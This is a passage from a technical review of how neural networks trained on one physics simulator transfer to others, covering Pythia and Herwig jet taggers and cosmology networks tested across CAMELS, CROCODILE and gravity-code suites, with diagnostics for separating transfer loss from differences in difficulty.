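| RMSE | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| R² | 0.80 | 0.80 |
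| Bias | 0 | +0.05 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 25 |

Every one of Q's estimates lies five stated standard deviations from the truth. RMSE and R² don't measure this, so they are the same for both networks, and an error of 0.05 on a range of 0.4 may seem tolerable. But a cosmologist who trusted Q's estimate of 0.30 ± 0.01 would confidently rule out the correct value of 0.25. Q behaves like a network that was accurate to 0.01 on its training simulator and kept that error bar on another one.

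### Why the whole table is needed

Suppose that a network trained on A has a higher error on B than on A. Training on A may have taught it the wrong relation for B. But B may also be a simulator in which the data say less about the label, so that even a network trained on B would do worse there. The increase in error is the sum of the two effects:

(A-trained on B) − (A-trained on A) = transfer loss + difference in difficulty.

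The transfer loss is the A-trained network's error on B minus the B-trained network's error on B. The difference in difficulty is the B-trained network's error on B minus the A-trained network's error on A. In the worked example with two inputs, the A-trained network's mean squared error was 0.211 higher on B than on A. The transfer loss accounts for 0.192 of this increase (0.220 − 0.028), and the remaining 0.019 arises because B is harder.

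Simulator B can also be easier than simulator A, which hides a transfer loss. If a network trained on A has the same error on both simulators, but training on B would have halved the error on B, the network has transferred badly.

Networks should be compared on the same test data. In a table with a row for each training simulator and a column for each test simulator, this means subtracting the entry for the network trained on a column's own simulator from the other entries in that column. Comparing entries along a row mixes the effect of transfer with differences in the difficulty of the test sets. The transfer loss can differ between the two directions. In the worked example, it is 0.192 from A to B and 0.462 from B to A. The subtraction also requires a network trained on the test simulator. Echeverri and colleagues had no network trained on Magneticum, so they could measure the error there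 but not the transfer loss.

### Jet tagging between Pythia and Herwig

Jet tagging sorts jets by the particle that started them. The network gives each jet a number, and physicists keep the jets above a threshold. They measure the result by signal efficiency, which is the share of wanted jets that pass, and background rejection, which is one divided by the share of unwanted jets that pass. A rejection of 10 means one unwanted jet in ten gets through.

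In 2016, Barnard and colleagues trained a network on about six million jet images simulated with Pythia. Its task was to pick out jets from W bosons, heavy particles that decay into two quarks, among ordinary jets from quarks and gluons. They then tested it on five versions of the parton shower from three simulators: two in Pythia, two in Herwig and one in Sherpa. At low signal efficiency, the background rejection on both Herwig showers was half that on Pythia's default shower. At a signal efficiency of 50%, the choice of simulator still changed the rejection by about 40%. The network did best on the shower it had been trained on, and the researchers suspected that it had learned some features specific to Pythia.

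Barnard and colleagues also sorted the jets with two standard measurements, the mass of the jet and a ratio that shows how clearly it has two prongs. These results varied between simulators about as much as the network's did. Aguilar-Saavedra later compared the two methods at a background rejection of 10. Depending on the simulator, the network kept between 40 and 56% of the W jets, and the two measurements kept between 35 and 52%. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from the test jets, which are easier to sort in some simulators than in others. Barnard and colleagues did not train a network on Herwig, so their study cannot isolate the transfer loss.

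*Deep learning in color* (Komiske, Metodiev and Schwartz, 2016) filled in the missing combinations for a different task, separating quark jets from gluon jets. It compared the network with simpler measures such as the number of charged particles in the jet and the jet's girth (the average distance of its momentum from the centre). The table gives the share of gluon jets that pass when half of the quark jets do (lower is better), for jets with about 200 and about 1,000 GeV of momentum across the beam.

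| Method | Pythia, 200 GeV | Herwig, 200 GeV | Pythia, 1,000 GeV | Herwig, 1,000 GeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 4.6% | 16.5% | 3.4% | 18.6% |
| Number of charged particles | 7.4% | 20.4% | 5.7% | 20.4% |
| Girth | 9.8% | 23.4% | 16.9% | 31.8% |

Every method, even a simple count of particles, does much worse on Herwig than on Pythia. The two simulators make similar quark jets, but Herwig's gluon jets look more like quark jets. Komiske and colleagues applied networks trained on each simulator to 200 GeV jets from both. The network trained on Pythia did about as well on Herwig jets as the one trained on Herwig. The much higher error on Herwig therefore arose almost entirely because its jets are harder to tell apart, with little or no transfer loss.

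The effect of changing simulators can depend on the kind of jet. In *A generic anti-QCD jet tagger*, Aguilar-Saavedra, Collins and Mishra (2017) built a network to find many kinds of heavy particle at once, using 17 numbers that describe how a jet's particles cluster around one or more axes. They trained one copy on Pythia and another on Herwig. For W bosons, the choice of training simulator hardly mattered. For a hypothetical "stealth boson", which decays in two steps into four bottom quarks, the copy trained on Pythia did significantly worse on Herwig jets than the copy trained on Herwig. Because the transfer to Herwig worked for W bosons, they traced the problem to the simulation of the stealth bosons rather than of ordinary jets. Averaging the results over all types of signal could easily have hidden this problem.

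In 2022, Aguilar-Saavedra repeated the comparison with a newer method that also gives the network the jet's mass and momentum. In 18 test cases, the choice of test simulator mattered far more than the choice of training simulator. The training simulator's effect was insignificant for jets with two prongs and small for jets with three or four, where it grew with the jet's momentum. Stealth bosons stood out less than they had in 2017.

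Aguilar-Saavedra also found some negative transfer losses. The network trained on Pythia was slightly better at finding two-pronged jets even in Herwig data, while the one trained on Herwig was usually better at finding four-pronged jets even in Pythia data. A network trained on one simulator should be the best possible on that simulator's data, but only on average over everything in its training set. These networks learned several types of signal together, and he thinks training on Pythia produced a trade-off that favoured two-pronged jets. A small negative loss on one type of signal is therefore not a sign of a faulty test.

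Conversely, a steady score may hide a loss, as in the work of Fedkevych and colleagues on b jets. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a random signal jet a higher number than a random background jet. Guessing gives 0.5. Their network, trained on Pythia, scored 0.708 on Pythia and 0.709 on Herwig. When they first stripped the jets of soft, hard-to-model radiation, the score rose from 0.689 on Pythia to 0.704 on Herwig. They took this as a sign that the method is stable, which is plausible. But the rise also suggests that Herwig's stripped jets are easier to sort, and a network trained on Herwig might have scored higher still. The AUCs from training on the two simulators differed by 1 to 5%, which leaves room for a modest transfer loss.

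### Accuracy and stability since 2024

*Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) examines whether the most accurate taggers are also the most sensitive to the simulator. The collaboration, which runs one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, compared six networks that identify jets from top quarks. One network took 15 quantities designed by physicists as input, while the other five took the individual particles in the jet. All six were trained on about nine million simulated jets. The collaboration then changed the simulation of the test jets and recorded how each tagger's efficiency changed.

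This comparison is more careful than a plain swap of Pythia for Herwig, which changes both the parton shower and the model that binds quarks and gluons into particles. For the background jets, the collaboration changed only the shower in one comparison, using two versions of Herwig, and only the binding model in another, using two versions of Sherpa. For the top-quark jets, it had to change both at once. The most accurate taggers had the largest uncertainties. The collaboration describes its method as approximate and unsuitable for a physics measurement, but good enough for comparing taggers.

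In *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025) found a similar trade-off across a wider range of methods, from simple particle counts to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained everything on Pythia and measured the percentage difference in AUC between Pythia and Herwig. More complex networks had a higher AUC but also a larger difference. Gambhir and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by training simple networks to imitate a complex one. Many of these improved, but none beat the best existing combinations of accuracy and stability.

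The comparison contains no taggers trained on Herwig, so it does not establish that complex networks learn more of Pythia's peculiarities. In the 2016 results at 200 GeV, the neural network let through 3.6 times as many gluon jets in Herwig as in Pythia, compared with 2.8 times for the particle count and 2.4 times for girth. The network was the most accurate method and had the largest relative change, yet retraining it on Herwig brought almost no benefit. An accurate tagger may change more because it makes fuller use of a real difference between quark and gluon jets that is weaker in Herwig.

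A second experiment by Gambhir and colleagues gives better evidence of a failure to transfer. They used two networks to estimate the fraction of quark jets in a mixed sample. In a Pythia sample where the true fraction was 0.50, the larger network's estimate was 0.490 ± 0.005. In a Herwig sample with the same fraction, it was 0.296 ± 0.007. The error bars show how much the estimate varied when the network was trained ten times. The Herwig estimate is 29 error bars from the true value because all ten trained networks make nearly the same error. The smaller network, which is less accurate but more stable, also failed, with an estimate of 0.336 ± 0.016.

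This is compatible with the finding that a network trained on Pythia sorts Herwig jets about as well as one trained on Herwig. AUC and background rejection at a fixed signal efficiency depend only on how the network ranks the jets, so neither changes if all the outputs shift on Herwig jets but keep their order. Estimating a fraction requires outputs that are correct as probabilities, so the same shift biases the estimate.

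Gambhir and colleagues next corrected the estimates with additional networks trained to distinguish Pythia jets from Herwig jets. The larger network then gave 0.529 ± 0.006, which they classed as biased, and the smaller one gave 0.478 ± 0.017, which they classed as unbiased. The two estimates are wrong by similar amounts, 0.029 and 0.022, so the classifications differ largely because the smaller network's error bar is wider. The smaller network is more clearly better at a true fraction of 0.25, where its error was 0.018 and the larger network's was 0.055.

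Dependence on the simulator remains a practical problem. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) names the shower and the binding of particles as the dominant theoretical uncertainties in the performance of taggers. It is less clear how much of this is transfer loss. The studies that trained on both simulators found little loss for most signals, but they date from 2016 to 2022 and used fairly simple networks. Neither the ATLAS Collaboration nor Gambhir and colleagues retrained their taggers on a second simulator, so their results do not show how large the loss is for the newest designs. *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025) describes ATLAS's own transformer for separating quark and gluon jets.

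### Galaxy luminosities and colours

Transfer losses are larger in cosmology. Lovell and colleagues trained a network on each of four suites and tested each network on all four. On the suite they were trained on, the networks predicted Ω_m well, with an RMSE of 0.03 in IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and SWIFT-EAGLE and 0.07 in Astrid. The fluctuation amplitude σ_8 was harder to predict, with an RMSE ranging from 0.05 in IllustrisTNG (R² = 0.81) to 0.09 in Astrid (R² = 0.38). With a couple of exceptions, chi-squared was between 0.76 and 1.55, so the uncertainties were about right.

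When networks were tested on suites they had not been trained on, R² was below 0.5 for both parameters in every combination. The drop in accuracy depended on the direction of the transfer and on the parameter. The network trained on SIMBA estimated Ω_m poorly in all three other suites. The network trained on IllustrisTNG estimated Ω_m comparatively well in SWIFT-EAGLE, but it did worst on that suite for σ_8. Ranking the suites by their similarity to IllustrisTNG would therefore give a different order for each parameter.

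Lovell and colleagues describe the result for Ω_m in SWIFT-EAGLE as comparable to Astrid's error within its own suite. They report an RMSE of 0.7, evidently a typo for 0.07, since the true values and the estimates both lie between 0.1 and 0.5 and so cannot differ by more than 0.4. Even 0.07 is hard to reconcile with an R² below 0.5, because over this range it corresponds to an R² of about 0.6. The figure is therefore best taken as approximate.

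The comparison with Astrid also understates the transfer loss, because it uses different test data. A network trained on SWIFT-EAGLE has an error of 0.03 on SWIFT-EAGLE, less than half the transferred network's 0.07. In squared errors, the transfer loss is 0.0049 − 0.0009 = 0.0040. If both networks are close to ideal, their estimates for the same SWIFT-EAGLE universe typically differ by the square root of this, about 0.06. On Astrid, an error of 0.07 would mean no transfer loss. For σ_8 in Astrid, there is little accuracy to lose, because always answering 0.80 gives an error of about 0.115, not much worse than the 0.09 of a network trained there.

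Galaxy colours could partly explain why Ω_m carries over comparatively well from IllustrisTNG to SWIFT-EAGLE. In IllustrisTNG, information about Ω_m comes mostly from the colours. Both suites produce separate groups of red and blue galaxies, while SIMBA and Astrid produce a single, mostly blue group. But σ_8 does not carry over, even though a higher σ_8 has a similar effect on the colours in both suites, enlarging the red group and shrinking the blue one.

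The difference in galaxy numbers can explain at most part of the failure. SWIFT-EAGLE has roughly three times as many faint galaxies as IllustrisTNG, and the estimate of σ_8 relies on brightness counts as well as colours. But Lovell and colleagues got similar results when they used only the counts, only the colours, or coarser bins for both. They attribute the failure to the simulators' different recipes, which leave little overlap between the suites in the detailed distributions, and to their own model of starlight and dust, which has too few adjustable parameters to bring the suites closer together.

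## Finding out what the network relied on

Scores show how much accuracy a network loses on another simulator, but not which inputs caused the loss. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing at a time, such as the range of the test data, a single parameter of the recipe, or the inputs themselves. In the most complete example, the CROCODILE test of September 2026, Nagamine and colleagues applied a network trained on IllustrisTNG to 201 CROCODILE simulations and then checked several explanations for its failure.

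### Selecting the same kind of galaxy

Genel and colleagues had trained the network on 1,024 simulated cubes, each about 240 million light-years wide. Its input is a galaxy graph like the one Villanueva-Domingo and Villaescusa-Navarro used, but each point also carries the galaxy's velocity along one direction. Lines connect galaxies less than about 10 million light-years apart. The network again receives the logarithm of the number of galaxies as a separate input. On new IllustrisTNG simulations, its error was 0.035 for Ω_m and 0.093 for σ_8. Its σ_8 estimates were not much better than always answering 0.80 (R² = 0.34).

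Nagamine and colleagues froze the weights and built the CROCODILE graphs by the same rules, except for the rule that decides which galaxies to include. Genel and colleagues had kept every galaxy with at least 20 star particles, the units in which a simulation represents stars, each as heavy as millions of suns. In CROCODILE, the number of star particles that one gas element produces is a varied parameter, running from one to four. At four, each star particle has a quarter of the mass it has at one, so a galaxy with a quarter of the stellar mass would pass the same cut. The sample size would have changed with this parameter merely because of how the program divides up its stars.

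They therefore selected galaxies by stellar mass, using a threshold of 20 times the typical mass of an IllustrisTNG star particle, or about 290 million solar masses at the standard parameter values. The exact threshold mattered little, since lowering it by 23% changed the errors by at most 5% on the first 128 runs.

Even with this selection, raising the parameter from one to four increased the number of galaxies above the threshold from 5,100 to 9,200, with the cosmology and random seed fixed. Changing only the seed alters the number by about 2%. Nagamine and colleagues suggest that lighter star particles release their supernova energy in smaller packets, which heat the surrounding gas less effectively and let more stars form. The parameter therefore affects how the simulation forms stars, although it appears to set only the resolution.

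### How the predictions failed

On the 201 CROCODILE runs, the error in Ω_m was 0.132, nearly four times the error on IllustrisTNG. The error in σ_8 was 0.124, a third higher than on IllustrisTNG. R² was about −0.4 for Ω_m and −0.2 for σ_8, so the network did no better than a constant answer. Its estimates clustered towards the middle of the training range, so it overestimated low values and underestimated high ones. For several runs with a true Ω_m between about 0.35 and 0.5, it estimated only 0.07 to 0.12, and one estimate was negative, which is physically impossible.

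The stated uncertainties did not grow with the errors. Chi-squared averaged 30 for Ω_m and 25 for σ_8, excluding the three worst runs for each parameter, as in the IllustrisTNG analysis. With those runs included, the averages rise to 56 and 265.

### Narrowing down the cause

Nagamine and colleagues first looked for a range mismatch and found that 46 of the CROCODILE runs contained more galaxies than any of the 1,024 IllustrisTNG simulations, whose maximum was 24,396. On the other 155 runs, the error in Ω_m was only 0.053, and chi-squared fell to 4.6. These figures imply that the 46 runs had a typical error of about 0.26 and contributed nearly 90% of the total squared error in Ω_m.

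The network was more accurate on the 155 remaining runs, and its lower error was not simply a result of discarding runs with extreme values of Ω_m. The errors and R² values together imply that the true values of Ω_m had a standard deviation of about 0.11 in both the full test set and the 155 runs.

The same restriction helped much less for σ_8. The error fell from 0.124 to 0.107, and chi-squared only from 25 to 22. The overconfidence in σ_8 persists even when the number of galaxies is similar to that in the training data, so too many galaxies can't be the main reason for it.

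Nagamine and colleagues next tested the network on 27 runs that all use CROCODILE's standard parameters and differ only in their random seeds. Each contains about 6,000 galaxies, well within the training range. The network overestimated Ω_m by 0.013 and σ_8 by 0.028 on average, with chi-squared values of 1.1 and 1.4. The predictions therefore fail only when CROCODILE's parameters differ from the standard ones, which rules out the simplest explanation, that any change of code and recipe is enough to ruin them.

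This result is limited evidence that the network can estimate the parameters in CROCODILE, because the standard values, Ω_m = 0.30 and σ_8 = 0.80, lie exactly in the middle of the training range. A network that had learned nothing and always gave the middle values would also pass. In another set of runs, only Ω_m varied, through 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the estimates were 0.14, 0.24, 0.34, 0.40 and 0.45. The network therefore clearly responds to Ω_m in CROCODILE, although its estimates for the extreme values are too close to the middle. Nagamine and colleagues report no matching series for σ_8, so the good result at 0.80 is little evidence that the network can estimate other values.

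The most revealing runs varied only the number of star particles per gas element. As the number of galaxies rose from 5,100 to 9,200, the network's estimate of σ_8 rose from 0.74 to 0.89, although the true value stayed at 0.80. That shift is about 2.5 times the network's stated uncertainty. The estimate of Ω_m fell slightly, from 0.34 to 0.31. The network therefore mostly associates extra galaxies with larger fluctuations, and not with more matter.

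Finally, Nagamine and colleagues checked for a direct effect of feedback. The 46 runs with too many galaxies tended to have weak supernova feedback and high values of Ω_m and σ_8. Across all the runs, the error in Ω_m (estimate minus true value) correlated with the strength of the supernova momentum (0.28) and with the supernova energy (0.27). After they controlled for the logarithm of the number of galaxies, these correlations were 0.00 and −0.12. Within the training range, the quarter of runs with the largest errors in Ω_m did not differ significantly from the rest in any of the 26 parameters.

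### How much galaxy number explains

Nagamine and colleagues conclude that, in this test, the network lost accuracy because it had to extrapolate in galaxy number, not because the recipe had features that were missing from training. This is mostly right for Ω_m. The errors are concentrated at galaxy numbers outside the training range, and an earlier network trained on Astrid, whose catalogues cover a much wider range of galaxy numbers, transferred well.

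The largest errors are also in the expected direction, but their size is harder to explain. In the runs that varied the star particles, the estimate of Ω_m fell by 0.03 while the number of galaxies rose by a factor of 1.8. If the estimate kept falling linearly with the logarithm of the galaxy count, it would drop by about 0.14 between 5,100 galaxies and the roughly 80,000 in the richest CROCODILE catalogue. The worst estimates were too low by 0.23 or more. Either the estimate falls more steeply outside the training range, which is common when networks extrapolate, or something else about these crowded catalogues contributes.

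The vanishing correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because feedback helps determine how many galaxies form. If weak feedback produces too many galaxies and the excess causes the error, controlling for the number of galaxies will remove the correlation even though feedback is the original cause. Thakkar and Shah (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification*. Their networks classify each galaxy's surroundings as a void, sheet, filament or knot, the four kinds of large-scale structure. Five of 18 correlations between simulation parameters and the network's score were significant, but none remained so after they controlled for the number of galaxies and the share of them in voids. They warn that this neither proves that the parameters act through those two quantities nor rules out a direct effect.

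With 201 runs, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.07, so the remaining correlation of −0.12 could be noise or a weak direct effect. The comparison of the worst quarter with the rest also has only about 40 runs on one side, which is too few to detect a subtle dependence on feedback.

The conclusion doesn't hold for σ_8. The estimate moved by 0.15 between 5,100 and 9,200 galaxies, far below the training maximum, so the number of galaxies matters even without extrapolation. The problem is a changed relation, because the same number of galaxies goes with different values of σ_8 in the two suites. Nagamine and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to the number of galaxies causes the overconfidence within the training range. They checked only the errors in Ω_m, not those in σ_8, for links with feedback.

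The chi-squared value of 22 has a quoted uncertainty of ±6. If that is the standard error of a mean over 155 runs, the individual values have a standard deviation of about 75, so a minority of very overconfident runs must produce much of the average. A useful next step would be to find out what those runs have in common.

Two further experiments could settle most of these questions. The first is to change the galaxy count, which the network receives as a separate input, while keeping the graph fixed. The runs with different star particles don't isolate the effect of this input, because they also change which galaxies form and where. The second is to train a network on CROCODILE. Without that network, nobody can tell how much of the remaining error is transfer loss and how much arises because CROCODILE's galaxies carry less information about the cosmology.

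### Removing inputs

Removing an input is a more direct way to learn whether a network needs it. Genel and colleagues did this with two kinds of data from IllustrisTNG, the power spectrum and maps of matter, retraining the network each time they changed the input. One network used the power spectrum, divided into 397 bins by length scale, and dropping the two bins for the largest scales made essentially no difference. Simulations half as wide cannot contain those scales, so the larger simulations must have improved the estimates of σ_8 in some other way, probably by reducing the noise in the bins that both sizes share.

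In a second experiment, Genel and colleagues trained networks on maps of all the matter in a slice of the simulation, with and without each map's average density. Without the average, the error in Ω_m was four to six times as large, at about 0.04 instead of 0.008 for the smaller simulations. The error in σ_8 hardly changed. The networks that had the average were also more accurate than the average alone would allow, since its scatter from slice to slice was two to three times their error. Genel and colleagues infer that these networks start from the average density and correct it using the detailed structure of the map.

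If two inputs carry the same information, retraining without either one leaves the error unchanged, even if the original network used both. These experiments also stayed within IllustrisTNG, so they show which inputs help there but not which ones fail on other simulators. To find a shortcut, one has to score the reduced network on both the training simulator and another. An input is very likely a shortcut if removing it raises the error on the training simulator but lowers it on the other, as with x2 in the worked example.

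Thakkar and Shah made this kind of comparison across simulators. They gave every network ten numbers describing the spacing and arrangement of galaxies around each galaxy. Five of the six network designs could also pass information between neighbouring galaxies. They trained each design separately on IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid and tested it on 100 new simulations from each suite. They scored the networks by macro-F1, which combines the share of a class's galaxies that the network finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right, then averages the results over the four classes. A perfect score is 1.

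Averaged over all nine pairings of training and test suite, the best design scored 0.652, and the design without information about neighbouring galaxies scored 0.481. Changing the training suite had a much smaller effect. When tested on Astrid, the best design scored 0.025 lower if trained on IllustrisTNG than if trained on Astrid. When tested on IllustrisTNG, it scored 0.011 higher if trained on SIMBA than if trained on IllustrisTNG. The arrangement of neighbouring galaxies therefore seems to provide useful information that carries over between suites.

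It is uncertain how useful the neighbour information is, because the network without it was also much smaller, with layers of 10 units compared with 80 in the best network. A simple network that did use neighbours, with layers of 15 units, scored only 0.522. Part of the gap between 0.481 without neighbours and 0.652 for the best network may therefore come from size and design rather than from the extra information. A cleaner test would remove only the neighbour information and keep the rest of the network the same.

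### Comparing a network's layers

A network transforms its input in a series of layers, and the numbers a layer outputs for an example are that layer's representation of it. Comparing representations can reveal a failure inside the network without the labels. *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys* (Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare representations in networks that estimate Ω_m and σ_8 from CAMELS maps.

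CKA tests whether two layers treat the same examples as similar. Take m maps and put one layer's outputs in a matrix X, with a row for each map. The product K = XXᵀ is then an m × m table of how similar each pair of maps is according to that layer. A second layer gives a table L in the same way. After centring both tables, so that the rows and columns each average zero, CKA is

CKA(K, L) = K·L / √[(K·K)(L·L)],

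where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding them up. The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the maps in the same pattern, whatever the overall scale of their outputs, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

Gondhalekar and colleagues calculated CKA between all pairs of layers in a network, using 50 maps at a time. The network that failed had been trained on IllustrisTNG maps of gas temperature. On new IllustrisTNG maps, its R² was 0.99 for Ω_m and 0.98 for σ_8, but on SIMBA maps these fell to 0.16 and −10.61. For σ_8 spread evenly over the CAMELS range, an R² of −10.61 means a typical error of about 0.39, almost the width of the whole range. By the CKA measure, early and late layers had dissimilar representations on IllustrisTNG maps. On SIMBA maps, large blocks of layers were nearly alike, so the later layers were adding little to what the earlier ones had done.

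The successful case was a network trained on SIMBA maps of total matter. Its R² values were 0.99 and 0.98 on both SIMBA and IllustrisTNG. The pattern of similarity between its layers was also much the same on both, although some blocks of similar layers remained.

CKA needs no correct answers, but there is little evidence that it works as a diagnostic. The study covers four combinations of training and test data, and the failing and successful cases differ in the type of map and the direction of transfer. It establishes no threshold above which similarity between layers signals a failure. CKA also cannot compare an IllustrisTNG map with a SIMBA map directly, because both tables must describe the same examples. Even a clear result would only show where in the network the problem occurs. Finding which feature of the gas temperature caused it would still require changing or removing parts of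 the input.

### Separating numerical from physical differences

When the code and the recipe both change, none of these tools can show which one caused the failure. The 2025 comparison of gravity codes by Bayer and colleagues isolated the effect of the code by leaving out gas and stars. Their network, trained on Gadget, failed on Ramses even though both codes solve the same equations. Blurring the maps removed the bias.

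Besides the large sets with varied parameters, Bayer and colleagues ran one simulation with every code from identical initial fluctuations and with identical parameters, so any difference between the resulting maps must come from the code or its settings. These runs included Enzo, which, like Ramses, refines its grid only where matter gathers, so they provided a second test of the explanation. The network made the same errors on Enzo as on Ramses, estimating Ω_m too high and σ_8 too low. It did well on Gizmo, which calculates gravity much as Gadget does. Each of these tests used only 15 maps cut from a single simulation, so the size of the bias is uncertain, but the network is unlikely to have made the same errors by chance on two codes with the same type of grid.

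The pattern of errors also helps to distinguish the two kinds of difference. The network's estimate of σ_8 was too low by a roughly constant amount on Ramses. It was also too low on IllustrisTNG maps, which include gas and stars, but by an amount that varied between simulations. Bayer and colleagues attribute this variation to the feedback parameters, which differ from one IllustrisTNG simulation to the next, whereas the resolution of Ramses affects every simulation in much the same way.

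They also measured how much the maps themselves differ, using PQMass. This method divides the space of possible maps into 50 regions and counts how many maps from each of two simulators fall into each region. If both sets come from the same distribution, a chi-squared statistic calculated from the counts averages 49. This statistic compares the two sets of maps and does not test a network's stated uncertainties. In comparisons with Gadget, the statistic was about 64 for Abacus, CUBEP³M and PKDGrav3 and about 77 for both Ramses and IllustrisTNG. After the maps were blurred over six pixels, the values for all five simulators matched the expected distribution.

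The network failed on the two simulators with the largest differences. But it was almost unbiased on the three codes at 64, even though their maps differed detectably from Gadget's. A measurable difference between two datasets is a reason to test the network, but it does not show that the network's predictions are wrong.

The CROCODILE test changed both the code and the recipe. The 27 runs with standard parameters are evidence against a purely numerical cause, because they use the same code as the runs where the network failed, and the network was calibrated on them. Nagamine and colleagues also ran gravity-only versions of their simulations from the same initial fluctuations. Testing a network trained on halos from another gravity code on these versions would be a more direct check, because no feedback is involved.

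### From symptom to next test

Each pattern of errors has a likely cause and a test that could confirm it or rule it out.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors occur mainly where an input lies outside its training range | Range mismatch | Score the network again within the range, and check that the labels are still as widely spread |
| Chi-squared stays high within the training range | Changed relation, or a range mismatch in a combination of inputs | Vary one recipe parameter with the label and random seed fixed, and see whether the estimate moves |
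| Estimates cluster near the middle of the training range | The data say little about the label, or the network cannot use what they say | Train a network on the second simulator and compare the two on the same test data |
| Results are good at standard parameter values and bad elsewhere | The standard values sit in the middle of the training range, or the recipes differ mainly at unusual settings | Vary the label alone, then each recipe parameter alone |
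| The error correlates with feedback until one controls for another quantity | Feedback acts through that quantity, or a direct effect is too weak to detect | Change that quantity alone in the network's input |
| Removing an input raises the error on the training simulator and lowers it on the second | Shortcut | Compare how that input varies with the label in the two simulators |
| Nearly every estimate is off by the same amount | Numerical difference, such as resolution | Rerun one code at another resolution, compare gravity-only runs, or blur both sets of maps |
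| Layers are much more alike on the new data than on the training data | The later layers no longer add information | Score the network on labelled simulations, then remove or change parts of the input |

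## Choosing inputs that mean the same thing in every simulator

The simplest remedy for a shortcut is to leave out inputs whose relation to the label depends on the recipe and keep those governed by physics that all the simulators share. In the worked example, training on x1 alone more than halved the error on B but made the error on A ten times as large. The increase on A measures the information lost by leaving out inputs. Researchers can always measure this loss, even when they have no second simulator to check whether the remedy works.

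### Halos

Halos are the easiest objects to try this on, because only gravity shapes them in a simulation without gas. Shao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained graph networks on halos from the gravity code Gadget and tested them on halos from five other gravity codes (*Robust field-level inference of cosmological parameters with dark matter halos*, 2022). They scored the networks by mean relative error, the average size of the error as a percentage of the true value. Always predicting 0.30 for Ω_m would give a mean relative error of about 44% over the CAMELS range.

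| Inputs for each halo | Error in Ω_m on new Gadget halos | Accurate on other gravity codes? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 17.4% | Yes |
| Position | 10.1% | Yes |
| Position and speed | 5.6% | Yes |
| Position, speed, concentration and maximum circular speed | 2.7% | No |

The most accurate network on Gadget is the only one that fails on other codes. It uses a halo's concentration, which describes how strongly its mass gathers at the centre, and its maximum circular speed, which also depends heavily on the inner region. Shao and colleagues believe the network fails because the codes differ most clearly there. A halo's overall speed depends more on its outskirts, which contain many of its particles. Leaving out the two inner properties raises the error on Gadget from 2.7 to 5.6%, but the network then works on the other codes. It also works on halos from Astrid, IllustrisTNG, Magneticum and SIMBA,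 although its training data contained no gas.

The fluctuation amplitude σ_8 is harder to estimate. A network given only halo positions had an error of 11.8%, barely better than the 13% from always answering 0.80. Adding each halo's mass lowered the error to 5.9%. The network with masses transferred to three of the other gravity codes, but on Enzo and Ramses it failed for catalogues that included halos of fewer than about 300 particles. It also failed on every simulation suite with gas, possibly because feedback changes halo masses.

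Shao and colleagues withheld mass from the Ω_m network for a different reason. They built each catalogue from all halos above a minimum number of particles. If the minimum is always 100 particles, the lightest halo in the catalogue has a mass of about 100 particles. Since particle mass is proportional to Ω_m in these simulations, a network could calculate Ω_m from the lightest halo alone. Such a network might even have passed the test on other codes, because those simulations used the same number of particles in the same volume, but this shortcut would provide no information about the real universe.

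### Galaxy positions and velocities

Observers can see galaxies but not halos, so De Santi, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust field-level likelihood-free inference with galaxies*, trained their networks on galaxies. The inputs included each galaxy's three-dimensional position and its velocity along the line of sight, the only component observers can measure. As in the earlier galaxy graphs, they also included the logarithm of the number of galaxies, which improved the results slightly.

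They linked galaxies closer together than about six million light-years and described each link between galaxies i and j by three numbers:

- the length of d_ij = r_i − r_j, divided by the maximum length of a link;
- the cosine of the angle between δ_i and δ_j;
- the cosine of the angle between δ_i and d_ij.

Here r_i is the position of galaxy i, and δ_i = r_i − c is its position relative to c, the average position of all the galaxies. Moving the whole catalogue changes r_i and c by the same amount, so δ_i and d_ij stay the same. Rotating the catalogue turns these vectors together, so their lengths and the angles between them stay the same. The network combines information from neighbouring galaxies by taking maxima, sums and averages, so their order in the catalogue doesn't matter either.

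Building in these symmetries prevents the network from using a structure's position or orientation in the training box, but it doesn't remove differences between recipes. Villanueva-Domingo and Villaescusa-Navarro had used the same symmetries, and their networks still failed on the other suite.

De Santi and colleagues also varied the minimum stellar mass for including a galaxy. They made ten catalogues from each simulation, each with a minimum drawn at random between about 190 and 390 million solar masses. The training data then contain different numbers of galaxies for the same Ω_m, which makes the exact number a less reliable clue. The variation also imitates part of the difference between recipes. If one recipe makes every galaxy heavier, more of them pass a fixed threshold, much as if the threshold had been lower.

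Shao and colleagues found this procedure crucial for halos, and their networks did not transfer when trained on only one catalogue per simulation. De Santi and colleagues report no such comparison for galaxies, so it is unclear how much the procedure contributed to their result.

The network was trained on 850 Astrid simulations. The tests used 50 new Astrid simulations and five other sets: IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Magneticum, SWIFT-EAGLE, and 1,024 simulations that follow the IllustrisTNG recipe but vary 28 parameters. The error in Ω_m was 0.043 on Astrid and between 0.015 and 0.047 on the other sets. Chi-squared was 1.6 on Astrid and between 0.2 and 2.4 on the others, so the stated uncertainties were at worst about a third too small.

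This is a far better transfer than any described so far for galaxies, but the scores make it look somewhat better than it is. The lowest error very probably comes from SWIFT-EAGLE, where all 64 simulations had Ω_m = 0.30, the middle of the training range. De Santi and colleagues also left out five predictions that were wrong by more than 3.7 times the stated uncertainty. One was on Astrid and four were on Magneticum, where they made up 8% of the simulations with varied parameters. They also singled out the Astrid network because it transferred best among those they trained, so its selection depended partly on the test sets.

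Even so, any transfer loss on IllustrisTNG must be small. A network trained on IllustrisTNG had an error of about 0.03, compared with at most 0.047 for the network trained on Astrid. The squared error is therefore higher by at most about 0.0013, a third of the increase that Lovell and colleagues' figures imply for their best transfer.

### Adding and removing inputs

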